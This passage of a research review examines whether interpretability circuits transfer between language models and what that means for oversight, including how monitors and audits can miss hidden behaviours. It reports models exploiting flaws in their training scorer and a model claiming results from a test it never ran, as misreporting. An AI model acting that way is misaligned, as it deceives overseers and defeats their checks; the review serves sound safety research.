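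Those most important edges are a chain of three: from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. The chain alone is 86.7% accurate. It probably isn't how GPT-2 does the task. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which push against the names they attend to. With its query and key inputs set to zero, it has to spread its attention evenly, so it should push down a name that occurs twice about twice as hard as one that occurs once. That would give the right answer by counting names, without any name movers or S-inhibition heads. (This explanation is an inference from how attention works.)

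In the intact model, removing any one of these three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Someone who tested edges one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Removing one link should already break a chain, so other paths through the same components probably contribute.

A stricter target leaves fewer circuits to choose from. With Edge Pruning, another search method, the lowest overlap between two runs was 0.064 when the circuit only had to favour the right answer, and 0.34 when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

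### Rare words and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's circuit depends on how common the words in the prompt are. The model had to copy from a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D ... A B C". They sorted words into four bands by frequency in Pythia's training data. Four conditions each used words from a single band, and a fifth mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times per condition with fresh prompts, producing 75 circuits.

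In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the same band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. Their overlap was 0.385, compared with an average of 0.366 across bands. The band did affect which edges ACDC selected, but the effect was small in every model, between 0.013 and 0.032.

The structural differences had almost no effect on what the circuits could do:

- A circuit found with one set of prompts kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy on another set from the same band.
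- Edges that appeared in only one condition's circuits, when added to the edges common to all five conditions, improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own.
- Swapping the residual stream between prompts from different bands changed the answer as reliably as swapping it within a band.

However, circuits did not transfer equally well in both directions. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the rarer words were 92.1% accurate on the more common ones, but circuits from the common words were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

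They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, with the prompt's first token indicating which to use. In six models, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLPs damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different parts. Circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

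### Variants of one task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about whether a task has one mechanism. They made 32 variants of four tasks. In one task, entity binding, the model reads a text such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to complete "Box D contains the". Its variants change, for example, the number of boxes or the position of the box the model is asked about.

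For each variant, they extracted a circuit with EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of edges. They then tested it on other variants in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than the target variant's own circuit by more than a noise threshold.

Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues treat only the seven pairs that failed in both directions as evidence of distinct mechanisms. If a circuit transfers in only one direction, its mechanism may include the other variant's, or the two may partly overlap.

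### Can both findings be right?

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Rai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | How common the words are | Wording, number of items, position, or type of name |
| How they chose edges | ACDC, by effect on the output | EAP-IG, top 5% |
| Measure of transfer | Mainly the share of right answers | Faithfulness, from logit differences |
| Repeated extraction | Three per condition | None; they resampled only the test prompts |
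| Evidence that the test can detect different mechanisms | Networks with two known routes | Circuits for different tasks failed on each other |

The two findings are compatible, mostly because the studies changed different things. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the steps of copying unchanged, but asking about the eighth box instead of the first may well require different steps. Earlier research that Rai and colleagues cite had found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding.

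Faithfulness is also more sensitive than accuracy. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4, the fully corrupted model's is 0, and a transferred circuit's is 1. The circuit still gives the right answer, so its accuracy is unaffected, but its faithfulness is only 0.25. Some of the 93 pairs that failed in at least one direction might have passed a test based on accuracy.

The lack of repeated extractions is a bigger problem for the claim that the mechanisms are distinct. Rai and colleagues estimated noise by resampling the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed, so their threshold doesn't include how much the circuit would change with new extraction prompts. Another of their experiments suggests that this change could matter. Llama's entity-binding circuit had a faithfulness of 0.60 on its own task. When half of the extraction prompts came from a different task, the circuits scored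 0.70, 0.75 and 0.79 on entity binding. The largest difference, 0.19, exceeds every noise threshold they report for entity binding in Llama, although the original circuit scored lower in this case.

The seven pairs are still good candidates for distinct mechanisms. The researchers also grouped individual prompts by which edges mattered for each, without using the variant labels. For all seven pairs, the two variants fell largely into separate groups. (A grouping like this could also reflect differences in wording.)

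The circuits in the seven pairs had a median overlap of 0.45, higher than the 0.385 for repeated extractions from the same band in Pythia-1.4b, so overlap alone can't show how much of the mismatch comes from the circuit-finding method.

### Circuits that matter to every task

High overlap can also mislead. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science questions, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They selected the top 10% of components for each prompt and defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its 1,000 prompts.

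These circuits were consistent from prompt to prompt, and removing them usually did more damage than removing random components of the same kinds. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP, a different way of scoring components, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits mostly contained the same MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

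Unlike circuits made of components, circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied widely between prompts. Removing a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's, but the neurons that recurred across prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse to isolate a task and neurons are too fine to characterise it.

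Two models that share most of the components of their addition circuits may therefore share only general machinery that they use for everything. A predictor could score well by labelling most MLP blocks as part of the circuit, without learning anything about addition.

### The control that a transfer claim needs

To separate the effect of the models from that of the method, researchers need to extract the circuit several times in each model, with fresh prompts and a different search order or seed each time. Let W be the average overlap between circuits from the same model, and X the average overlap between circuits from different models after matching their parts. The ratio X/W is 1 if changing the model makes no more difference than repeating the extraction.

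The same ratio works for comparing two conditions within one model:

| Comparison | W: repeated extraction | X: different conditions | X/W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency bands, Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.96 |
| Frequency bands, Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.95 |
| Copying and memorised answers, small transformers | 0.789 | 0.211 | 0.27 |

Most of the difference between the two Pythia models comes from less stable extraction. Without W, frequency would seem to matter far more in the larger one.

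Kong and colleagues found that the circuits in Qwen and its diffusion version had an overlap of 0.193 for indirect objects and 0.008 for Countdown. If the control, repeated extraction within Qwen, gave an overlap of 0.4 (an invented figure), the ratios of between-model to within-Qwen overlap would be 0.48 and 0.02. The Countdown circuits would still look almost entirely different, but for indirect objects, about three-quarters of the gap between 0.193 and a perfect match (0.6 out of 0.807) would be ordinary variation in the method.

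Researchers should make the same comparison for performance, since circuits with little overlap can do the same job. They should test whether a transferred circuit does worse on the target model than a second circuit extracted from the target itself. The transferred circuit should also do better than a random circuit of the same size and, because of Li and Subramani's result, better than a transferred circuit for an unrelated task.

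A test of a transferred circuit should keep only the edges in that circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, which leaves much of the rest of the model intact. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. A transferred circuit could therefore pass such a test even if most of its edges were wrong.

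This control takes a lot of compute. Finding the 75 circuits for the copying task took about 736 GPU-hours, in models far smaller than current ones. Some of the evidence for differences between models doesn't need the control, because it doesn't depend on extracting circuits. Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns and Gurnee and colleagues compared neuron activations, so unstable circuit extraction can't have caused the mismatches they found.

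### What non-unique labels do to a predictor

Training a predictor on correct labels can average them into a circuit that doesn't work, as the small XOR network shows. Suppose half of the training examples label neurons 1 and 2 as the circuit and the other half label neurons 3 and 4. A predictor trained on both will learn that each neuron has a 50% chance of being in the circuit. If it then has to return two neurons, it may return one of the four pairs that don't compute XOR, such as 2 and 3, instead of one of the two that do.

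Non-unique labels also limit how well a predictor can appear to do. In Pythia-1.4b, the overlap of 0.385 between repeated extractions means that two circuits of equal size have about 56% of their edges in common. ACDC itself would therefore get a precision of only about 0.56 if someone scored its second run against its first. A predictor with the same score might be nearly as good as the labels allow, or it might be making real mistakes, and the score wouldn't show which. (Networks trained to implement a known circuit mostly avoid this problem, because their training penalises other routes.)

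Consistently wrong labels can be worse than inconsistent ones because the errors are harder to notice. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. In the two Gemma models, over 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. A predictor trained only on EAP-IG labels could learn to favor MLP blocks and score well on more EAP-IG labels, yet do poorly at identifying which components a model uses for a particular task.

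A label can also merge two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues extracted a single circuit from an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts in Llama. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, although the circuit for each task failed on the other task. Fifteen percent of its edges came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the entity-binding circuit. A predictor trained on such a circuit would learn to group these edges together.

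Repeated extraction would improve the labels as well as the comparisons. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that combining three extractions by majority vote raised accuracy by about five percentage points. A label could also give the share of extractions that included an edge, rather than a yes or no, so that a predictor could distinguish stable edges from interchangeable ones. Those shares would not show which edges can replace each other. In the XOR example, every neuron would get 50%. Researchers would therefore also have to keep the separate circuits and check that any circuit the predictor returns can do the task.

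## Can a circuit be translated from one model to another?

Researchers can try to learn which parts of the target model correspond to which parts of the source, instead of copying labels. McCann fitted a rotation between two seeds of Pythia-70m, which was a simple case because it only translated coordinates between models of the same design. Others have tried to translate circuits between models of different sizes and designs.

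### Translating importance scores

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, translate circuits from a small language model to a larger one. Their method, DFA for short, works as follows:

1. Score every attention head and MLP block in the source by its estimated effect on the task, using gradients much as EAP does for edges. The scores form a row of numbers, s.
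2. Multiply s by a matrix W, which has a row for each source component and a column for each target component. The result is a score for every target component.
3. Turn each score x into a mask value m between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Run the target on a corrupted prompt, but set each component's activation to m times its clean value plus (1 − m) times its corrupted value.
4. Compare the target's output probabilities with those on the clean prompt, and adjust W to reduce the difference. A penalty on the average mask value stops W from simply restoring every component.

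As an invented example, suppose the source has two components with scores (2, 1), and W has rows (1, 0, −1) and (0, −2, 0). The three target components then have scores (2, −2, −2) and mask values 0.88, 0.12 and 0.12. If every component's activation is 5 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, the first component's activation becomes 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 1 = 4.52, and the other two become 1.48. The predicted circuit consists mainly of the first component.

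Training W uses the target model's behaviour and requires no circuit labels for that model. After training, a circuit for a new task can be translated by multiplying one set of source-model scores by W.

To test a translated circuit, Shao and colleagues keep a growing share of the target's components, starting with the highest-scoring, and measure the area under the faithfulness curve. They compare this area with the one they get from scores computed directly on the target. The table shows their results on multiple-choice questions, using the best of several training settings for each pair. The last column, calculated from their figures, counts only the improvement over an untrained W.

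| Source and target | Translated circuit | Direct result | Ratio | Ratio above untrained W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | about 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

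The 103% recovery overstates how well translation worked, because the direct method scored only 0.47 on the 3B Llama model. The translated circuits are about equally good in all three Llama pairs, but the recovery ratio halves for the 8B model because the direct method scores 1.02 there. An untrained W scores 0.25 on the 3B model, which would count as 53% recovery.

Translation can score much higher than the direct method when the direct method does poorly. On addition in the 3B model, the direct method scored 0.26, barely above an untrained W, and the translated circuit scored 0.51. Shao and colleagues suggest that gradient-based scores are cleaner in small models, so a small model can provide information that is hard to extract from a large one.

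### Does the source circuit matter?

W learns from the target's behaviour, so a translated circuit could be good without owing anything to the source. For any source scores s that are not all zero, and any desired target scores t, the matrix

W = sᵀt / (s sᵀ)

gives sW = t exactly. If training and testing use the same task, W can therefore learn a good mask for the target and treat the source scores as a constant. Testing on a task that was absent from training is more informative. For the pair from 1B to 3B, Shao and colleagues trained W on five tasks, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each task. They also ran four controls:

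| Change | Average score over six tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| Shuffle the source scores before applying W | 0.30 |
| Shuffle the columns of W, so that scores go to the wrong target components | 0.27 |
| Leave W untrained | 0.25 |
| Match layers by relative depth instead of training W | 0.25 |

This is good evidence that the source scores matter in this pair, but weaker evidence that W translates the mechanism for a particular task. W could do well by translating only the parts that many tasks share. Li and Subramani found that these shared parts make up most of such circuits. Giving W the source scores for a different task would test this, but none of the four controls does so.

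In Qwen, at least one control beat the best translated circuit on multiple-choice questions in all three pairs, with each of three scoring methods. With one method, shuffled source scores gave 0.60 in the pair from 0.5B to 3B, while the correct scores gave at most 0.36. Some of these differences may be noise, since there were only 50 test questions, but the 28% to 33% in Qwen is still not evidence that a circuit transferred.

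DFA also failed on indirect objects in GPT-2 small and medium, which probably share a circuit for the task. The direct method scored 1.42 in GPT-2 medium, while circuits translated from GPT-2 small scored 0.22 to 0.25. Translated circuits scored just as low when W had been trained on indirect objects, although the formula above shows that a suitable W exists for any single set of source scores. The problem is therefore probably how W was trained, and a failed translation is poor evidence that two models are mechanistically distinct.

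### Training on labels or on behaviour

For the Llama pair from 1B to 3B, Shao and colleagues also trained a second version of W by regression, using the target's directly computed scores as labels. This training ran no interventions on the target. A third version kept the behavioural training but replaced the matrix with a small neural network.

| Test task | W trained on labels | W trained on behaviour | Neural network trained on behaviour |
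|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Closely related to the training task | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Left out of training | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

Training on behaviour did better than training on the labels in every setting, but the labels were poor. They average only 0.38 when used directly as circuits, so a regression that reproduced them perfectly would have scored no higher. In the 8B model, the labels average 0.73 when used directly, and training on them might do better than training on behaviour. Shao and colleagues ran the comparison on only one pair.

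Label quality doesn't fully explain the result, because the regression performed worse than the labels it was trained to copy. One likely reason is that squared error weights a mistake equally wherever it occurs, while behavioural training penalises a mistake by how much it changes the output. Graph Circuit Learning also trains on labels, but its labels are correct by construction, so this comparison is weak evidence about it.

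The neural network fitted the training tasks better than the matrix did but transferred much worse to new ones. A good fit on the training tasks therefore does not indicate whether a map captures a real correspondence.

Behavioural training also requires running the larger target model on every training prompt, and the tests on unseen tasks used 30,880 to 65,170 prompts to train W. Direct scoring needs only a few forward and backward passes per prompt, so DFA saves work only if people reuse the same W for many tasks.

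### Features shared by two vision models

Heads and MLP blocks may be too coarse to translate well, and some researchers match features instead. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth et al., 2025) trained a single SAE on three vision models to reconstruct one model's activations for an image from another's. All three models shared many of the resulting features, and these tended to be the more important ones. Other features were specific to one model, DINOv2.

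A circuit shows how one step of a computation leads to the next, so features from a single layer aren't enough to describe one. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues) therefore builds on the cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates a model's MLP blocks using sparse features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to several later ones. The paper's version, Universal Circuits, learns one set of features for two vision models. For a given class of image, such as "rabbit", the method prunes the features separately in each model to get two circuits, then identifies the features that remain in both.

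The features shared by both circuits, typically a few hundred per pair of models, were enough to recover 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features existed in both models but belonged to only one model's circuit, which the researchers attribute to the models giving different weight to the same concepts. For those features, a label for what the feature represents would transfer between models, unlike a label for circuit membership.

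Thasarathan and colleagues also transferred a class from one model to another without further training the receiving model. This is stronger evidence than matching activations, because the receiving model could use what was transferred.

The 89% to 98% figures are relative to the learned circuits, so they leave out anything the transcoder failed to capture in the original models. The training is also designed to find shared features. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* reports that joint training finds shared representations that SAEs trained on one model miss. These representations may be real correspondences, or the training may have merged features that respond to the same images for different reasons.

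Cross-layer features could also hide differences in how two models compute. Since one feature can write to many layers, it can replace two successive steps, and the penalty on active features encourages this. Two models with different intermediate steps could then appear to have the same circuit. This is an inference from the design, and no one has measured the effect in Universal Circuits.

### Comparing explanations without finding them

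Before translating a circuit, it would help to know whether the two models have the same mechanism. Sun and Toneva address this question without interpreting either model, using a score based on an idea they call interpretive equivalence. The score separated sorting from counting, and GPT-2 from Pythia.

An implementation of an explanation is any circuit that the explanation correctly describes. Two explanations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. Comparing whole sets of circuits avoids the non-identifiability that Méloux and colleagues found.

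Sun and Toneva use the Hausdorff distance to compare explanations that are only roughly equivalent. This is the largest distance from any implementation of either explanation to the nearest implementation of the other. For example, suppose the implementations lie along a line, at 0 and 1 for one explanation and at 1 and 4 for the other. The circuit at 1 implements both explanations, but the distance between the explanations is 3, because the circuit at 4 is 3 away from the nearest implementation of the first explanation.

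Nobody can list every implementation of an unknown explanation, so the algorithm takes samples:

1. In each model, find components that don't affect the task, and patch them using another prompt. The result is a variant that should have the same explanation.
2. Check whether the first model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second model. The distance is the error left after the best linear map in each direction.
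3. Do the same with the models' roles swapped.
4. Repeat, and let x be the average number of times per round that a model was closer to its own variant. The score is 1 − |x − 1|.

If the models share an explanation, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so x is 1 and the score is 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, x is 2 and the score is 0. The average score between GPT-2 and Pythia is 0.13, which corresponds to an x of 1.87, so the models are closer to their own variants in about 94% of comparisons.

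Middling scores are hard to interpret. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts the next token in ordinary text, and got a score of 0.48, higher than the average of 0.43 between different sorting procedures. Predictions of closing brackets and end-of-sentence punctuation scored significantly higher than 0.48, which fits the idea that these predictions depend mostly on syntax.

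### What the guarantees require

Sun and Toneva proved two bounds on D, the distance between two explanations:

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ + 2ω

D ≥ (r − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

Here r is the distance between the two models' activations, and κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same explanation. The models' outputs differ by at most Δ. Each δ measures how far the relationship between a model's layers and its output is from linear, in both directions. L bounds how much a small change in a circuit can change the activations. The proof also assumes that the distance between circuits depends on a fixed set of observable components, which can be estimated from the activations with an error of at most ω.

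As an example with invented numbers, if both δs are 0.5, Δ and L are 1, and r is 8, then D is at least (8 − 2) / 2 = 3, so the explanations must differ. If r is 1 instead, the lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative. With r still at 1, both κs at 5 and ω at 0.5, the upper bound is 14, so the explanations could still be far apart.

The upper bound is tight only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small, that is, if all the implementations of an explanation are alike. An abstract description such as "find the names and drop the repeated one" has very different implementations, so the guarantee is weakest for the kind of description that transfers best. The δs are probably also large in language models, because early layers don't yet contain the answer.

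A high score also doesn't explain either model or label its parts. Someone still has to interpret one model and then find the corresponding parts in the other.

### Why a map can fit different mechanisms

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm, provided that different inputs always give different activations and the activations can produce every possible output. Such a map can recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's intermediate value itself, and that value can then be mistaken for one the network computed.

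Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with random, untrained weights on indirect object identification. They learned a map from each network's activations to the variables of an algorithm, then swapped a variable's value and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. The output matched the prediction 100% of the time, even though an untrained network cannot do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The simplicity of the map is therefore part of the evidence that a network implements the algorithm, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh simplicity against accuracy.

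Most researchers allow only linear maps, which rules out this extreme case. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses one argument for this restriction, that later parts of a system can easily read linearly decodable information. It also notes that small recurrent networks can store sequences in clearly non-linear ways, but that nobody has found a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model.

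Linear maps can still join models that work differently. In model stitching, researchers run the early layers of one network, apply a trained linear map (plus a constant), and feed the result into the later layers of another. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) cites earlier work that successfully stitched image classifiers trained to rely on different visual cues. For example, one network might recognise cows by their shape and another by the grass around them. If both represent "cow" at the layers where they are stitched, the map only has to connect one network's "cow" direction to the other's. The map then works on ordinary photographs, regardless of how each network recognised the cow.

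Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a stricter test. They adjust random noise until its representation in the first network almost exactly matches that of a real photograph. They then train the map to reproduce the second network's responses to these artificial images, and test it on real photographs. If the second network relies on details that the first ignores, it will respond differently to the artificial image and the real one, so the map will learn the wrong correspondence. Under this test, networks that relied on different cues looked much less alike, as did pairs in which only one network had been trained to resist adversarial images. Earlier stitching studies had judged the latter pairs similar.

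### What translation needs from the target

| Method | What it needs from the target |
|---|---|
| Rotation between seeds | Activations on the same text as the source |
| DFA | Activations, outputs and gradients on clean and corrupted prompts, for several tasks |
| Universal Circuits | Activations on the same images as the source, for joint training |
| Interpretive equivalence | Activations on the same sentences, and a list of components that don't affect the task |

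All of these methods need access to the target model's internals, so only the developer can use them to transfer labels to a closed model. They also need new data whenever the target changes enough to invalidate the map.

Checking a translated circuit by patching takes much less work than finding a circuit from scratch. The check should use a task that wasn't used to fit the map between the models. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the target model would show how much of the success comes from the map itself.

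The check should also include inputs on which different mechanisms would give different answers. For example, a map between a bracket network that counts and one that tracks nesting could fit perfectly on ordinary strings. For most tasks in a large language model, nobody knows which inputs would distinguish the mechanisms.

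## What does this mean for oversight that relies on labelled circuits?

Suppose a developer labels the circuit behind some unwanted behaviour in one model, such as lying to users, then looks for the same circuit in a new model and finds nothing. How reassuring that is depends on four conditions:

1. The labels are right about the source model.
2. The new model would produce the behaviour by the same mechanism.
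3. The method can find that mechanism in the new model.
4. The threshold for raising an alarm still suits the new model.

None of these four conditions is safe to assume. The labels for GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit are incomplete even for that model. GPT-2 and Pythia probably perform the indirect-object task differently. Graph Circuit Learning typically misses more than half of the true edges on networks built just like its training examples. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding given that the previous ones held, all four would hold about 66% of the time.

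The alarm threshold can fail even when everything else transfers. Suppose a monitor's scores on the source model follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless text and on 3.3 for the unwanted behaviour. A threshold of 1.65 catches 95% of the behaviour and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless text. If the new model represents the same feature half as strongly, every score halves. The behaviour now averages 1.65, so the monitor misses half of it, while false alarms almost disappear. A developer who tracked only false alarms would think the monitor had improved. This failure is easy to repair, because a developer can see from the new model's scores on harmless text that the threshold needs halving.

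A developer who trusts labels that don't fit a new model can miss a behaviour because it runs on an unlabelled mechanism, or can blame, remove or edit a component that does something else in that model. For example, copy suppression heads make GPT-2 small worse at identifying indirect objects but make Pythia better, so removing them from Pythia because of the GPT-2 labels would make it worse at the task. A wrong edit can even look successful if the model uses the labelled components for everything, because removing them will suppress the unwanted behaviour along with much else.

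### How much does a clean audit tell a developer?

In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden behaviour. The audit falsely flags 5% of the harmless models. It detects the behaviour 95% of the time when the source model's mechanism produces it, and the developer assumes this detection rate also holds for new models.

Now suppose that only 30% of the hidden behaviours run on the labelled mechanism. The audit catches 95% of those, but it flags the other 70% only 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags harmless models. Overall, it detects 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 5% = 32% of the hidden behaviours.

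| Out of 1,000 models | Detection of 95% | Detection of 32% |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour, alarm | 95 | 32 |
| Hidden behaviour, clean result | 5 | 68 |
| Harmless, alarm | 45 | 45 |
| Harmless, clean result | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean result | 5 in 860, or 0.6% | 68 in 923, or 7% |
| Chance of a hidden behaviour after an alarm | 95 in 140, or 68% | 32 in 77, or 42% |

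Before the audit, the chance of a hidden behaviour was 10%. A clean result lowers it to about 0.6% if the detection rate is 95%, but only to about 7% if the rate is 32%. The developer can't tell from a clean result which rate applies, and the false-alarm rate doesn't help because it is 5% in both cases. The developer needs the detection rate on mechanisms unlike the labelled one, which tests on the source model can't supply.

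### What has to carry over to a new model?

Tools for reading a model's internals differ in how much they depend on transfer. A trained circuit predictor depends on it entirely, because it learns from labelled components of other networks and is meant to work on a new network without further training.

A linear probe depends much less on circuit labels transferring between models. It multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and sums the results to get a score. The weights suit one model's coordinates, so researchers fit a new probe for each model. They can do this because the labels describe texts rather than components, and a story about an angry character is about anger whichever model processes it. *Emotion Probes*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's work on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes computed this way from the model's own activations on synthetic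 stories. However, fitting a probe requires texts that bring out the state in question, and there are none for a behaviour nobody has yet triggered.

Other researchers train a language model to describe activations in words. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering free-form questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models for this on about a million examples. The models had to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, answer yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and predict the words before or after an activation. All these answers come from the text, so no one has to label a circuit.

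An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trained weights. The researchers add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The added vector always has the same length as h, so the size of the target's activations doesn't matter, but their direction does. If someone rotated the target's residual stream, the formula would pass the rotated vector uncorrected to an oracle trained on the old coordinates. This is presumably one reason Karvonen and colleagues used each oracle only on its own base model and fine-tuned versions of it.

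The oracles worked on fine-tuned versions without retraining. One test used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. The oracles matched or beat every alternative, including methods that only prompt the model, on three of four auditing tasks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) relies on the same kind of transfer, using an oracle trained on the base model to examine whether a fine-tuned version represents its situation as a test.

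Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) needed even fewer labels in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the target model. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and the NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Only the first phase of training uses labels, which are text summaries written by another language model.

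| Tool | What the labels describe | What must be new for each model | What has to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained circuit predictor | Parts of other networks | Nothing | Labels from one mechanism to another |
| Linear probe | Texts | The weights and threshold | Example texts to real use |
| Activation oracle | Texts, with questions and answers | The oracle, unless the target is a fine-tuned version | Simple questions to hidden behaviours |
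| NLA | Texts, in the first phase only | Both networks | Descriptions of ordinary text to hidden behaviours |

Probes and explainers therefore avoid most of the problem of mechanistically distinct models, but they give an auditor less information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA shows what an activation encodes at one point and can't reveal the algorithm a model implements. An NLA would give similar descriptions of two models that represent the same answer after computing it differently.

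Explainers can miss things too. One test model secretly exploited known flaws in the system that scored its training. NLAs that read a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions of this motive, but NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. The descriptions also contain many false details about the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in broad themes that recur over several tokens.

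### Can one explainer read several model families?

The 2024 report *Meta-Models* is an early claim of success across model families. It used Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft, to explain Llama 3.1 8B. But Phi-2 was trained on Llama's activations, so the experiment did not test it on a new model. A further test with a third model, InternLM, repeated the entire set-up, including the training. The results also varied a lot with the training data. An explainer trained on sentiment alone detected lies with about 75% accuracy, but adding emotions and language identification to the training reduced accuracy to roughly chance.

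*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) comes closer to a finished explainer that works on a new model family. It splits the explainer into a decoder, which answers questions about activations, and an adapter, which converts the activations into a form the decoder can read. The researchers trained both parts on Llama, froze the decoder, and trained only a new adapter for Qwen3-4B. The answers scored 0.347 for similarity in meaning to the reference answers, compared with 0.344 when both parts were trained on Qwen and 0.234 for an activation oracle.

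The skill of putting activations into words seems to transfer between model families, but the translation from each model's coordinates does not. The questions were about the content of the input, such as a person's profession or the gist of a passage, so the result doesn't show that the decoder would recognise a concealed goal in a new family.

A 2026 forum post, *explaining sae features with foreign natural language*, used even less training. The author fitted a linear map from a layer of Qwen2.5-7B to a layer of Gemma-3-27B using 1,000 sentences, then passed 45 SAE feature directions from Qwen through it. Gemma's NLA, which had not been trained on Qwen, described the mapped directions. Its descriptions were more similar to those from Qwen's own NLA for the same features than to descriptions of other features. With one refinement, the average difference in cosine similarity was 0.21.

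Some meanings changed in the transfer between models. A feature for food and recipes in Qwen was described for Gemma as one for preparing mushrooms. An auditor without a native explainer would have no reason to doubt that description. The test covers one pair of models and few features, and the two NLAs could share mistakes. It suggests that a linear map can give an auditor a rough first reading of a new model, but a safety claim needs more precision.

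### What Anthropic uses, and what refitting costs

Anthropic's recent audits use explainers made for the model being audited, not circuit labels from other models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the procedure. A Claude model with access to an NLA read transcripts that other monitors had flagged and looked for places where the NLA's descriptions of the activations included something the audited model had not written. The Claude model then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

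In one case, the model reported results from a test it had no way to run. At those words, the NLA described the test as invented. Anthropic found several patterns of this kind but judged that none indicated significant misalignment.

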